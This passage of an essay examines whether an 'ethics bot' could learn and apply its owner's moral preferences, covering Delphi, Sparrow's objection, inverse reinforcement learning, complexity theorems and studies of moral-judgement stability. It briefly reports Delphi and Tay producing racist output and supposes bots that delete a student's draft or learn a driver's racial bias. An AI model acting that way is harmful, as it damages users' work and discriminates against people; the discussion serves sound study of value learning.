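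Delphi's failures began to circulate soon after the researchers put it online in October 2021. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save another, and Delphi's answer was no. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, it then rated killing one person to save 100 as acceptable, but not killing one to save 101. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

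Delphi did well on the examples with bears and children, where the exceptions are subtle, and badly on those with 100 and 101, where a very simple rule would have been enough. A particularist would not expect this pattern. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that the reasoning part of moral thought does depend on rules. Someone who can work out that Jane should not gratuitously lie to Mary can also work out that Mary should not gratuitously lie to Jane, and they doubt that a system built purely on associations would reliably do the same.

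Delphi's designers have since built a hybrid version that combines Delphi's own verdicts, including those on parts and paraphrases of a situation, with ten general principles such as "do not kill". It then selects the judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did 3.7 points better on morally charged questions designed to make it err, and 2 points worse on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily moral decisions.

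Delphi also learned something different from what an ethics bot would have to learn. Its training judgements came mainly from educated white Americans, and its answers represent that group in general, so a high score doesn't show that it could predict what one particular American would choose. Delphi sorts actions into good, bad and "discretionary", which means that the decision is up to the individual. For the automatic scores, the researchers merged the discretionary actions with the good ones because the boundary between the two was often unclear. That is reasonable for testing whether a program can recognise wrongdoing, but an ethics bot is meant to handle the discretionary actions. Delphi may correctly report that there is nothing wrong with driving past a hitchhiker, but that doesn't settle whether the owner's car should stop.

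### Adam's app

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, raises an objection that would stand even if a machine's answers were always accurate. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam asks the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. If they continue it, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam is torn, so he consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which predicts what a panel of experts would advise "with astounding accuracy". He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

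Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish, and I suspect most people would agree. But nobody would call Brian foolish for using an app to calculate the compound interest on a mortgage, or Charles for letting a reliable garage decide how to fix his car. If the garage turns out to be wrong, Charles can tell himself that he made a sensible choice, but if Adam comes to believe that his app was wrong, Adam will be the one who feels remorse, and having followed the best advice available won't help.

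The argument, which draws on the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, goes as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who can't pass the responsibility for it, or the remorse, to anyone else.
2. The weight that moral advice deserves depends partly on the life and character of the person giving it.
3. A machine has no life that could lend weight to its words, and we cannot make sense of its feeling remorse.
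4. So a machine can neither make moral decisions of its own nor advise people on theirs with any moral authority.

Sparrow allows that a machine could still offer advice as a book does, for instance by explaining what a utilitarian would consider.

The Etzionis could accept all of this, because their bot makes no moral decisions of its own. When it tells the car to turn off the engine at stops, the concern for the environment is the owner's. Similarly, a secretary who turns down an invitation to a pig roast because her boss is a vegetarian doesn't have to be one herself, and her boss isn't relying on her wisdom about animals. Sparrow's conclusion sounds a little like the Etzionis' proposal. He writes that if machines cannot be ethical, then human beings do all the ethics involved in using AI, whether as designers or users.

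He adds, though, that if a moral question arises that neither group anticipated, one or both of them will be responsible for what the machine does. An ethics bot would often put its owner in this position, since its purpose is to spare her from considering every choice in advance.

### A wide margin at night

The reply assumes that reading a preference is different from making a moral judgement. That distinction is plausible for familiar choices, but less clear when the bot has to apply a preference to a case its owner never considered.

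For example, Etzioni and Etzioni want the bot to leave pedestrians extra room. If a woman has always slowed down for people on foot and kept well away from them, her bot would infer that she respects pedestrians and set her car to keep its distance.

One night the car comes up behind a young woman walking alone on a narrow road with no pavement. The car has room to pass her legally but not with the usual wide margin, so it follows her at walking pace for half a mile. The bot has kept closely to the record of its owner's driving, but she is terrified. The owner would have driven past at once, or pulled over until she was well ahead.

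The bot correctly inferred that its owner respects pedestrians, but it did not work out what respect required on that road. Her driving fits both "keep well away from pedestrians" and "don't frighten or endanger them", and by day both rules lead to the same driving. Choosing between them at night takes some understanding of why a wide margin matters, the kind of understanding that McDowell thought no set of rules could supply. So the Etzionis can't keep moral judgement out of the bot altogether, because to follow someone's values in a new situation, it has to work out what those values require there.

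It doesn't follow that the bot needs a life and a character. It needs to know that a car creeping along behind a lone woman at night will scare her, and people have written about that often enough for a language model to pick it up. The bot must reach the answer its owner would have reached, but it doesn't have to be capable of remorse if it gets it wrong. Much the same reply applies to a second argument from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, that a machine whose decisions matched a good person's would still not be acting for the right reasons. This may matter a great deal if the machine is a weapon deciding whom to kill, but when a car leaves a pedestrian some extra room, it is enough for the owner to have the reasons.

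But a bot can predict its owner's answer only if the owner would have reached one. For pedestrians and idling engines, the owner usually would have. But Adam doesn't know what he wants to do, and may find out only by struggling with the decision. Sparrow thinks that how people respond to a dilemma can reveal something new about them, and sometimes even change the dilemma. If so, any preference a bot attributed to Adam beforehand would be made up. How often people's preferences are unsettled in this way is an empirical question.

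A bot that had studied Zack instead would not help either. In Sparrow's story, Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but who has often put his own family first. His books suggest that he would want the doctors to save the three strangers, while his conduct suggests that he would want to stay alive for his son. A bot could report both facts accurately, but someone would still have to judge which should count.

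### What is common and what is right

Kim and colleagues turn the familiar gap between what people prefer and what is right into an argument against relying on machines that learn morality only by observing people:

1. What people do and prefer is a matter of fact.
2. No valid argument leads from facts alone to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. So what a machine learns by observing people cannot, by itself, tell it what it ought to do.

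They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. When users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in the same way, and Microsoft shut it down. They think better data would not fully solve the problem, because someone needs ethical principles to decide which data are better. Asking professionals wouldn't solve it either, since research has found that ethicists' judgements are also open to bias.

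The Etzionis agree with the sceptics on this point, which is why they didn't want cars to learn "what is common" from millions of drivers. They cite an experiment by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most people wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but wanted their own car to protect them. A carmaker that simply followed its customers' wishes would build cars that put their passengers first.

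They think their own bot escapes the objection because it only reports its owner's preferences, and only where the law leaves the choice to her. But the bot's designers need one moral premise to get from her preference to an instruction, which is that her machines ought to do as she prefers in such matters.

Kim and colleagues consider a cruder premise of this kind, that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They concede that it would fill the gap in the logic, but ask what could justify it. The Etzionis' premise is easier to defend because it covers only choices that society already leaves to individuals. If a woman may buy the dirtier fuel herself, it is hard to object to her car buying it for her without also objecting to the law. The premise concerns her freedom to choose and doesn't imply that she has chosen well.

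So I think the logical objection doesn't rule out the bot. The psychological research that Kim and colleagues cite is a bigger problem. People often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by favouring members of their own group. Suppose a man sincerely believes in treating everyone alike. Over the years he has stopped for about thirty hitchhikers, nearly all of them white, and has driven past many who weren't white, without realising it. A bot that learned from his driving would tell his car to stop for white hitchhikers, and it would be predicting his behaviour very well. He would be appalled to find out. The bot would have failed by its owner's own standards, so we can recognise the failure without a theory of what is right.

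Delphi offers some hope that a program can learn how people's ideals differ from their practice. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 8,094 statements that various groups have basic human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Its answers contradicted 1.3% of them and were most biased against people of low social standing. When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the figure fell to 0.2%. Kim and colleagues would object that what people think should happen is still only a fact about them. But the driver in the hitchhiker example would much rather his car followed his beliefs about how to treat people than his past behaviour, and Delphi learned about such beliefs from what people said.

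Kim and colleagues would instead have the machine start from principles. Each principle would imply a factual test for a plan of action, and the machine would use observation only to check whether the plan passed. This might well stop a car from discriminating among hitchhikers. But someone would have to choose the principles, and if that were not the owner, the car would no longer be following her values alone.

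### Which requirements are at risk

The claim that morality can't be codified is mainly a problem for the requirement that a bot apply preferences to new kinds of decision. It is especially problematic for Donati and colleagues' sixteen categories, since a particularist would deny that a preference in one scenario must hold in another just because both involve the same considerations. Delphi provides some evidence that a program can do without such categories, but only for widely shared opinions and not for one person's preferences.

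Sparrow objects to his imaginary app even though it is astoundingly accurate, so his argument concerns whether the owner would endorse the bot on reflection, not how well it predicts. Someone could agree with everything her bot had done and still feel that she should have faced one of the decisions herself, perhaps the one about donating her organs. The argument also makes it doubtful that a bot could extend people's preferences to decisions as grave as Adam's, if people settle what they want only by facing such decisions.

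The four requirements do not include being right, so the gap between what people prefer and what is right does not directly undermine any of them. The unnoticed biases do put two of them at risk, because a bot that infers its owner's preferences from his conduct may pick up habits he would disown, and then he will not endorse the result.

These arguments give little reason to think that a program could not predict a person's moral choices. A sceptic who denies that even prediction is possible will have to argue that the bot has too little evidence, for instance by showing that everything a person has ever done fits several quite different accounts of what she values.

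## Whether mathematics rules ethics bots out

The Etzionis saw no obvious logical reason why nobody could build an ethics bot, but several theorems might supply one. Some theorems about evidence show that a record of what a person did always fits more than one account of what she wants. Some about computation show that no program can answer certain questions, or that probably none can answer them in a reasonable time. Each theorem rules out ethics bots only if its assumptions hold for them and it still applies to a bot that only has to be right most of the time.

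### Thrift or the environment

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the problem of evidence most closely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers give a machine a reward function, a rule for scoring what it does, and the machine works out how to score well. The inverse problem is to watch someone who is already doing well by her own standards and work out what those standards are. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given course of behaviour scores at least as well as any other. There are a great many, including one that gives everything a score of zero and so makes every course of behaviour equally good.

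Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of a woman's scores, or adding ten to each, doesn't change her ranking of the options, and the ranking is all the bot needs. But other reward functions all fit what she has done so far and still give different predictions about what she would do next.

Suppose a bot has data on three of a shopper's choices. She takes the bus to work ($3 and 1 kg of carbon dioxide) instead of a taxi ($15 and 4 kg). She bought a second-hand coat ($40 and 1 kg) instead of a new one ($120 and 20 kg). She heats her house to 64°F ($90 and 200 kg a month) instead of 70°F ($120 and 270 kg). The figures are invented, but such choices are common. The bot models her as picking the option with the lowest total cost, which is the price plus *v* dollars per kilogram of carbon dioxide, where *v* is what she would pay to keep one kilogram out of the air.

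She makes the same three choices whether *v* is zero, 50 cents or anything in between. At zero she is merely thrifty and takes the bus because it is cheap, while at 50 cents she cares a good deal about the climate. Even a woman who liked pollution would make these choices, provided she wasn't willing to pay more than about 43 cents for each extra kilogram. A thousand more purchases of this kind would not distinguish the thrifty shopper from the green one, because the cheaper option is always the cleaner one too.

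Then her car needs fuel. An ordinary tank costs $50 and emits 120 kg, and a cleaner one costs $56 and emits 90 kg. If she is merely thrifty, she will want the ordinary fuel, which is $6 cheaper. If *v* is 50 cents, the ordinary tank has a total cost of $110 (50 + 120 × 0.50) and the cleaner one $101 (56 + 90 × 0.50), so she will want the cleaner one. The total costs are equal when *v* is 20 cents. The bot has to tell the car which fuel to get, but it can't tell which one she would want, even though it could have predicted every purchase she ever made.

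More varied evidence would help. If the price of the cleaner fuel goes up and down, and she buys it at $59 but not at $62, the bot can infer that *v* is between 30 and 40 cents, which it could not have learned from a thousand bus rides. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if people's choices are partly random in a particular way, an observer can identify their rewards after seeing them act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of concern for the future.

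So this kind of underdetermination, in which the same behaviour fits several different sets of preferences, is a shortage of evidence that the right evidence could resolve. The shortage can still be serious. A woman who lives in one town on one income may go for years without having to choose between saving money and protecting the environment, and the Etzionis wanted the bot to instruct her car the first time she had to.

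### A shopper who wants the opposite

All of this assumes that the shopper chooses what she prefers, but people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge the odds. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn about someone without knowing how rational she is. They divide a person into her reward function, which represents what she wants, and her "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees her actions but neither of these parts.

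Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour the observer saw.

Nobody believes that people are like that. We usually reject silly explanations using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account that fits, but the paper's surprising result is that this doesn't work here.

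If we score each option as minus its total cost, the shopper whose *v* is 50 cents gives the cleaner fuel −101 and the ordinary fuel −110. She is rational, so she picks the higher score and buys the cleaner fuel. A second shopper wants to waste money and pollute the air, so her scores are +101 for the cleaner fuel and +110 for the ordinary fuel. But she is so bad at getting what she wants that she always picks the lower score, and she buys the cleaner fuel too. She also takes the bus, wears a second-hand coat and sits in a cool house, though she wants the opposite. The two shoppers will always act the same way, whatever happens to the price of fuel, so even varied evidence of their behavior can't show which of them wants what.

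Simplicity doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because the account of the perverse shopper is just that of the rational one with two minus signs added. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that the two accounts are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language, meaning one in which a short program can do something like reverse a sign.

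Some absurd accounts are probably simpler than the true one. One is that the shopper wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she always wants to do exactly what she is doing and never makes a mistake. Neither adds much to a bare description of her behaviour, whereas the true account would have to include how much each of her biases distorts each of her choices. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of those people would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but do not prove it.

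They also give a more natural example than the perfectly perverse shopper. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, but either one explains the call.

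### What a bot would have to assume

The Etzionis could not find a logical reason why ethics bots can't be built, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is probably the closest thing to one. It rules out a bot that infers what its owner wants from her conduct alone, without assuming anything about how people turn their wants into actions.

The theorem does not rule out predicting what a person will do. It assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and shows that even this isn't enough to reveal what she wants. If a bot only has to buy the fuel its owner would have bought, it doesn't need to know whether she is a rational environmentalist or someone who wants to pollute but always chooses wrongly, since both would buy the cleaner fuel. In familiar conditions, then, a bot can do its job without a unique answer to what its owner wants.

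The theorem matters when a bot is supposed to do more than copy its owner's choices. A driver who stops almost only for white hitchhikers may have a bias he would disown, or he may prefer to choose that way. Predicting every stop he would ever make would not reveal whether he would be content with the pattern or ashamed of it. Of the four requirements for an ethics bot, the one most at risk is therefore that the owner endorse the result on reflection.

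To get further, the bot needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They point out that the theorem also applies to people watching other people, yet people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. When a man finds that he has a flat tyre and kicks the car, his neighbour doesn't wonder whether he likes flat tyres and is bad at showing it. So people must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour alone.

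These assumptions aren't the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. But the very mild assumption that people usually choose what they prefer is enough to rule out the perverse shopper, and a bot's designers could reasonably build that assumption in.

The bot could also ask the shopper, "Would you pay $6 more for a tank of cleaner fuel?" The question is easy to answer, and the answer would show which side of 20 cents the shopper's *v* falls on. An answer is only another piece of behaviour, and the perverse shopper would presumably answer perversely, but it is reasonable to assume that most people who say they would pay for cleaner fuel don't actually prefer the dirtier kind. The bigger drawback is that asking departs from the Etzionis' plan of relying on what people do. The departure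 is small if the bot asks one question when the shopper's past choices don't provide the answer, and this is still far from giving the shopper a menu of a hundred settings.

### Learning somebody's mistakes

Even a mild assumption about how people choose can lead a bot to get their preferences badly wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. If a bot assumes that she usually chooses what she prefers, apart from occasional random mistakes, she appears to like losing sleep over deadlines that she then misses. In fact she underestimated the work, as people tend to. A bot that assumed a different bias could do even worse. If it assumed that she overvalues immediate pleasures,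 it might infer that she enjoys writing all night and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn them. They used simulated people so that they would know the right answers. Each simulated person walked around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty, and every step had some chance of slipping sideways. Some planned perfectly. Others could see only nearby rewards, or underestimated the risk of slipping into a penalty, or set off for a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way. There were twelve kinds, and half of them also chose their moves with some randomness.

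The program was given 8,000 demonstrations and inferred what each walker wanted. To score it, the researchers calculated how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on its conclusions. The average was 67% when the program assumed that the walkers were perfectly rational, and 80% when it assumed that they were rational apart from random slips. The score rose to 86% when the program started from the assumption that they were roughly rational and learned how they planned. It reached about 90% when the researchers revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, so that the program could learn about the walkers' mistakes directly.

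They also removed the starting assumption, and the average fell to under 3%, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. But the program without the assumption was better at predicting the walkers' moves. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards alone, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming rough rationality. It had found some combination of wants and planning that produced the right moves, although the wants were nearly useless as a guide to what the walker valued.

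An ethics bot that accurately predicts choices its owner made but that were withheld from it may not have discovered her values. In the experiment, testing prediction alone would have selected the program that had learned the least about values. The bot's designers would also need to check what it has inferred she wants, perhaps by showing her its conclusions.

The experiment is far from real life, and Shah and colleagues call their results mixed. To learn how people plan, the program had to use a neural network that only approximated planning, and the approximation hurt its results more than the learning helped them. For the walker who made no mistakes, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that machines will need some knowledge of human biases from the start, at least for the foreseeable future.

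Later work is more encouraging about how accurate that knowledge has to be. No model of a person is perfect, so the approach would be hopeless if a tiny error in the bot's model of its owner could produce an enormous error about her values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions under which this doesn't happen and every improvement in the model also improves the inferred values. In its simulations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values when those conditions were likely to hold.

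Biases can even help an observer work out what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a hole that a walker might fall into. A rational walker avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An over-optimistic walker risks falling in and heads straight for her favourite.

### A million cases and twenty weights

A bot has to assume something about the shape of people's preferences, as well as about their mistakes. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the reason with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. Whatever method the program uses, it will be right every day in one of the eight possible sequences of weather and wrong every day in another. It will be right twice in three of the others and once in the remaining three. Averaged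 over all eight, no method is better than tossing a coin. This is a simple case of the No Free Lunch theorem. Forecasters do better than a coin because some sequences of weather are more common than others, and their methods suit the common ones.

The same applies to moral preferences. Suppose a bot describes every decision by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether someone is in danger, whether it is dark, and whether helping would make the owner late. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. If the owner's answer in each case could be anything, the bot could infer nothing from her answers in a million of them about the rest. To be right nine times out of ten, it would have to see her decide four-fifths of the cases and guess the others, getting half of those right by luck. If she made ten decisions a day, each in a different case, this would take about 230 years.

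Now suppose her preferences are additive. Each feature has a weight, positive if it counts in favour of helping and negative if it counts against. The bot adds up the weights of the features that are present, and she helps if the total is above zero. The bot now has only about twenty numbers to learn, even though there are still over a million cases.

Stenseke gives a standard formula for how many examples a learner needs:

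*n* = (1/ε) × ln(|*H*|/δ)

Here |*H*| is the number of rules the learner is choosing between, ε is the share of mistakes it may make, and δ is the risk that it ends up with a rule that makes more. If each weight is a whole number from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ possible rules, but the formula uses the logarithm of that number, which is only about 48. For a bot that is wrong at most one time in ten, with a 5% risk of doing worse, *n* is about 510. At ten decisions a day, that takes less than two months.

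The calculation favors the bot because it assumes that the owner always follows one of these rules and that her future decisions will be of the same general kind as her past ones. It also assumes that the weights add up, whereas particularists think that a feature's weight depends on what else is true. The bot could allow for this by also giving each pair of features a weight. There are 190 pairs, so it would have to learn 210 weights instead of twenty, and would need about 5,100 examples, or nearly a year and a half of decisions. If it also had to allow for exceptions to the exceptions, it would need weights for the 1,140 groups of three features.

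So a bot can learn from a realistic amount of evidence only if its designers assume a good deal about how its owner decides. Stenseke thinks the main difficulty with machines that learn morality is justifying such assumptions, more than the amount of computing, because the assumptions must partly settle in advance what the machine is supposed to discover. This objection is serious for a machine that tells people what is right, but less serious for an ethics bot, because the bot's assumptions are about how one person decides, and her choices can prove them wrong. If the additive rule keeps failing to predict decisions that the bot has not seen, its designers can try a different one.

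### The engineer and the railway switch

A different group of theorems would apply even if the bot had all the relevant evidence. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes an engineer who installs new software to control a railway switch. She used to be a notorious villain and says she has repented. But the software might contain an instruction that, on a certain date or after a certain signal, will send a train down a track where people are working. She hands over the complete code, and a robot must hold her in custody if the software is malicious and release her if it is not.

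No program can get the answer to this case right for every piece of software the engineer might have written, even though the case has one right answer, all the information is available, and no chance is involved.

The proof depends on the halting problem, which Alan Turing investigated in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and no program can tell in every case whether a given program will finish. Suppose somebody had written a perfect predictor. It would then be possible to write a contrary program that runs the predictor on the contrary program's own code and does the opposite, running forever if predicted to stop and stopping if predicted to run forever. The predictor is wrong about the contrary program either way, so it was not perfect.

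For any program, the engineer can write switch software that, on receiving a signal *n* characters long, runs the program for *n* steps and diverts the train only if the program has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous if the program would ever stop and harmless otherwise. So a robot that could always tell whether software is dangerous could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

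Englert and colleagues conclude that any robot controlled by an ordinary computer will sometimes fail to find the right choice. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the robot would fail. They acknowledge that the cases where it fails may be rare and artificial. Virus scanners have the same theoretical limitation, but people still find them useful.

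There is a further reason not to worry about ethics bots, which is that the robot in the story knows what it is supposed to value and just can't work out whether some software is safe. A bot serving a guard in the same position would have to predict what he would do without knowing whether the software was safe. He couldn't wait forever to decide, and he might well refuse to install the software and let the engineer go home. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software does what it should. The guard's bot could then check the proof instead of searching the software for every possible trick.

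### Too many combinations

Even when a program could find the answer eventually, it might take too long. Stenseke's example is a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where some ingredients that are delicious alone are horrible together. To be certain of making the best salad, you would have to consider all 1,073,741,823 combinations. At one a second, this would take about 34 years, and each extra ingredient would double the time.

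Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. Many problems seem intractable, including a large family called NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves any of these quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Stenseke examined the problems a machine would have to solve to follow each of the main ethical theories, and found computational difficulties in almost all of them. A machine that tries to bring about the best consequences has to compare combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of actions. One that tries to follow rules has to reason about what other people will do, and sometimes has to solve logical problems that, like the halting problem, no algorithm can solve in every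 case. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". In many cases, even finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the best is intractable.

That last result doesn't rule out approximate bots, because it is about approximating the best answer according to a theory, and an ethics bot has to approximate what its owner would decide. Suppose a woman can choose among 30 charities. There are over a billion ways to pick some of them, and finding the combination that would do the most good might well be intractable. She doesn't try to find it. She quickly settles on two she has always supported and one whose collector came to the door, and the bot only has to predict those three.

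Stenseke's own view of human morality supports this reply. He proposes that moral thinking must be tractable, since people do it with limited time and brainpower. If he is right, some reasonably quick procedure produces the owner's decisions, and a computer could in principle run it. An owner who told her bot to do as much good as possible with her money would be giving it a much harder problem, and would have to accept a decent answer instead of the best one.

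However, a quick procedure may be very hard to discover from examples. The additive rule with twenty weights belongs to a type that Stenseke discusses. If the owner always follows her rule, a standard method finds suitable weights quickly, even when there are many more than twenty. But if she sometimes departs from it, as any real person would, finding the weights that best fit her choices is NP-hard. This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because a bot doesn't need the best weights, and statisticians routinely fit good enough ones to untidy data. Stenseke grants that such theorems may have limited relevance to what machine learning can do in practice, where programs keep doing things that looked impossible a decade earlier.

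### Dr. Ingenia's problem

One theorem, if it applied, would rule out even a mediocre ethics bot. It appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to show that nobody can produce a humanlike mind by training a program on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her data consist of situations and what people did in them, without errors or sampling bias. The data may even come from a single individual, in which case her task is much like building an ethics bot.

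She also needs only a method with a reasonable chance of producing a program that picks humanlike behaviour somewhat more often than random guessing would. According to van Rooij and colleagues, even this is intractable, meaning that the time she needs soon becomes astronomical as the situations become more complicated.

The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem known to be hard. The problem starts with examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia's method worked, she could train a program on the examples and see whether it beat chance. The first case must hold if it did, and the second if it didn't. Her method would therefore quickly solve a problem that is believed to have no quick solution. If that belief is right,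 no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in the hard problem could come from anywhere. A method might be excellent at learning how people behave but useless on examples that a mathematician has chosen to be difficult. It would then not solve the hard problem, so its existence would not produce a contradiction. If her method had to work on examples of every kind, the proof would work, but it would show only that some patterns are impossible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

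Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to recognise what is in the photographs, although programs have been learning to do so since at least 2012.

This reply looks right, and it repeats the earlier point about the million cases. If a person's decisions could follow any pattern at all, no bot could learn them, but people's decisions are more regular than that. Someone who gives up her seat to a pregnant woman on Monday will probably do it again on Tuesday, even if the bus is a different colour.

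Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that such learning is possible. Somebody might still repair the theorem by showing that human behaviour, or an important part of it, is as hard to learn as the mathematician's examples. Finding some behaviour that no program could predict would not be enough, because such behaviour is easy to find. Guerzhoy mentions a person who encrypts messages with a secret key that is missing from the training data. Similarly, no bot could predict the donations of a man who draws the names of charities out of a hat, but that would not be a reasonable objection to the bot. A useful theorem would have to start from an accurate description of how people make the moral choices they care about, including how often a person faced with the same choice again decides differently.

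## Whether people have stable moral preferences to learn

Suppose a woman lets her car stop for a hitchhiker on Monday and tells it to drive on when a similar hitchhiker appears on Thursday, although she has just as much time and the road is just as safe. If many of her moral choices are like this, more evidence and faster computers won't help a bot much, because there may be no fixed preference for it to find. The objection goes like this:

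1. A bot can learn someone's moral preference only if the preference lasts from the time the bot observes her until the time it acts for her.
2. People often answer the same moral question differently on different days, though nothing relevant has changed.
3. So on many moral questions people have no lasting preference, and a bot that reports one has made it up.

The Etzionis can't easily deny that people change their answers, since they used the same fact as an argument against polls. But how often people do so has to be measured, and even frequent changes wouldn't strictly show that they lack stable preferences. A person with a steady preference might still give the wrong answer now and then, just as someone who knows how to spell a word sometimes misspells it.

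### The same two patients, again and again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and gave them 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers switched the patients' positions and shuffled their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

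The researchers measured response stability, the percentage of times a person gives their more common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It is 100% for someone who always picks the same patient and 50% for someone who picks each patient equally often.

On the easy pairs, where nearly all participants agreed with each other, each participant's own answers were also consistent about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the second study, average stability was between 85.8% and 87.9%. In one of these pairs, one patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Choices split 53 to 47, and stability averaged 86.4%. The first study found higher stability, between 90% and 95%, on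 the pairs that were meant to be hard, but two of those three did not divide people much.

Some people chose the same patient every time they saw a hard pair, while others chose each patient about half the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study always chose the same patient in each of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the pair just described, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). The better explanation is that the two options were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people's answers were less stable when the two patients' total scores were nearly equal.

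In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

People waver about other dilemmas too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented participants with the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, participants judged whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants switched between saying that the person should and should not.

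Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, is an author of all three studies. None of them involved real decisions, and the participants in the kidney studies were members of the public with nothing at stake. Real doctors might be more consistent because they have thought about such cases before, or less consistent because someone could die. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to choosing fuel.

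### The accuracy ceiling

We can use these figures to calculate an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor can reach when people answer the same question differently at different times.

Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a question with probability *q*, and each answer is independent of the others. A bot knows her usual answer but nothing about the occasion, such as whether she slept badly. If it always predicts her usual answer, it is right with probability *q*. If it predicts the other answer some of the time, with probability *r*, then

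accuracy = (1 − *r*)*q* + *r*(1 − *q*) = *q* − *r*(2*q* − 1)

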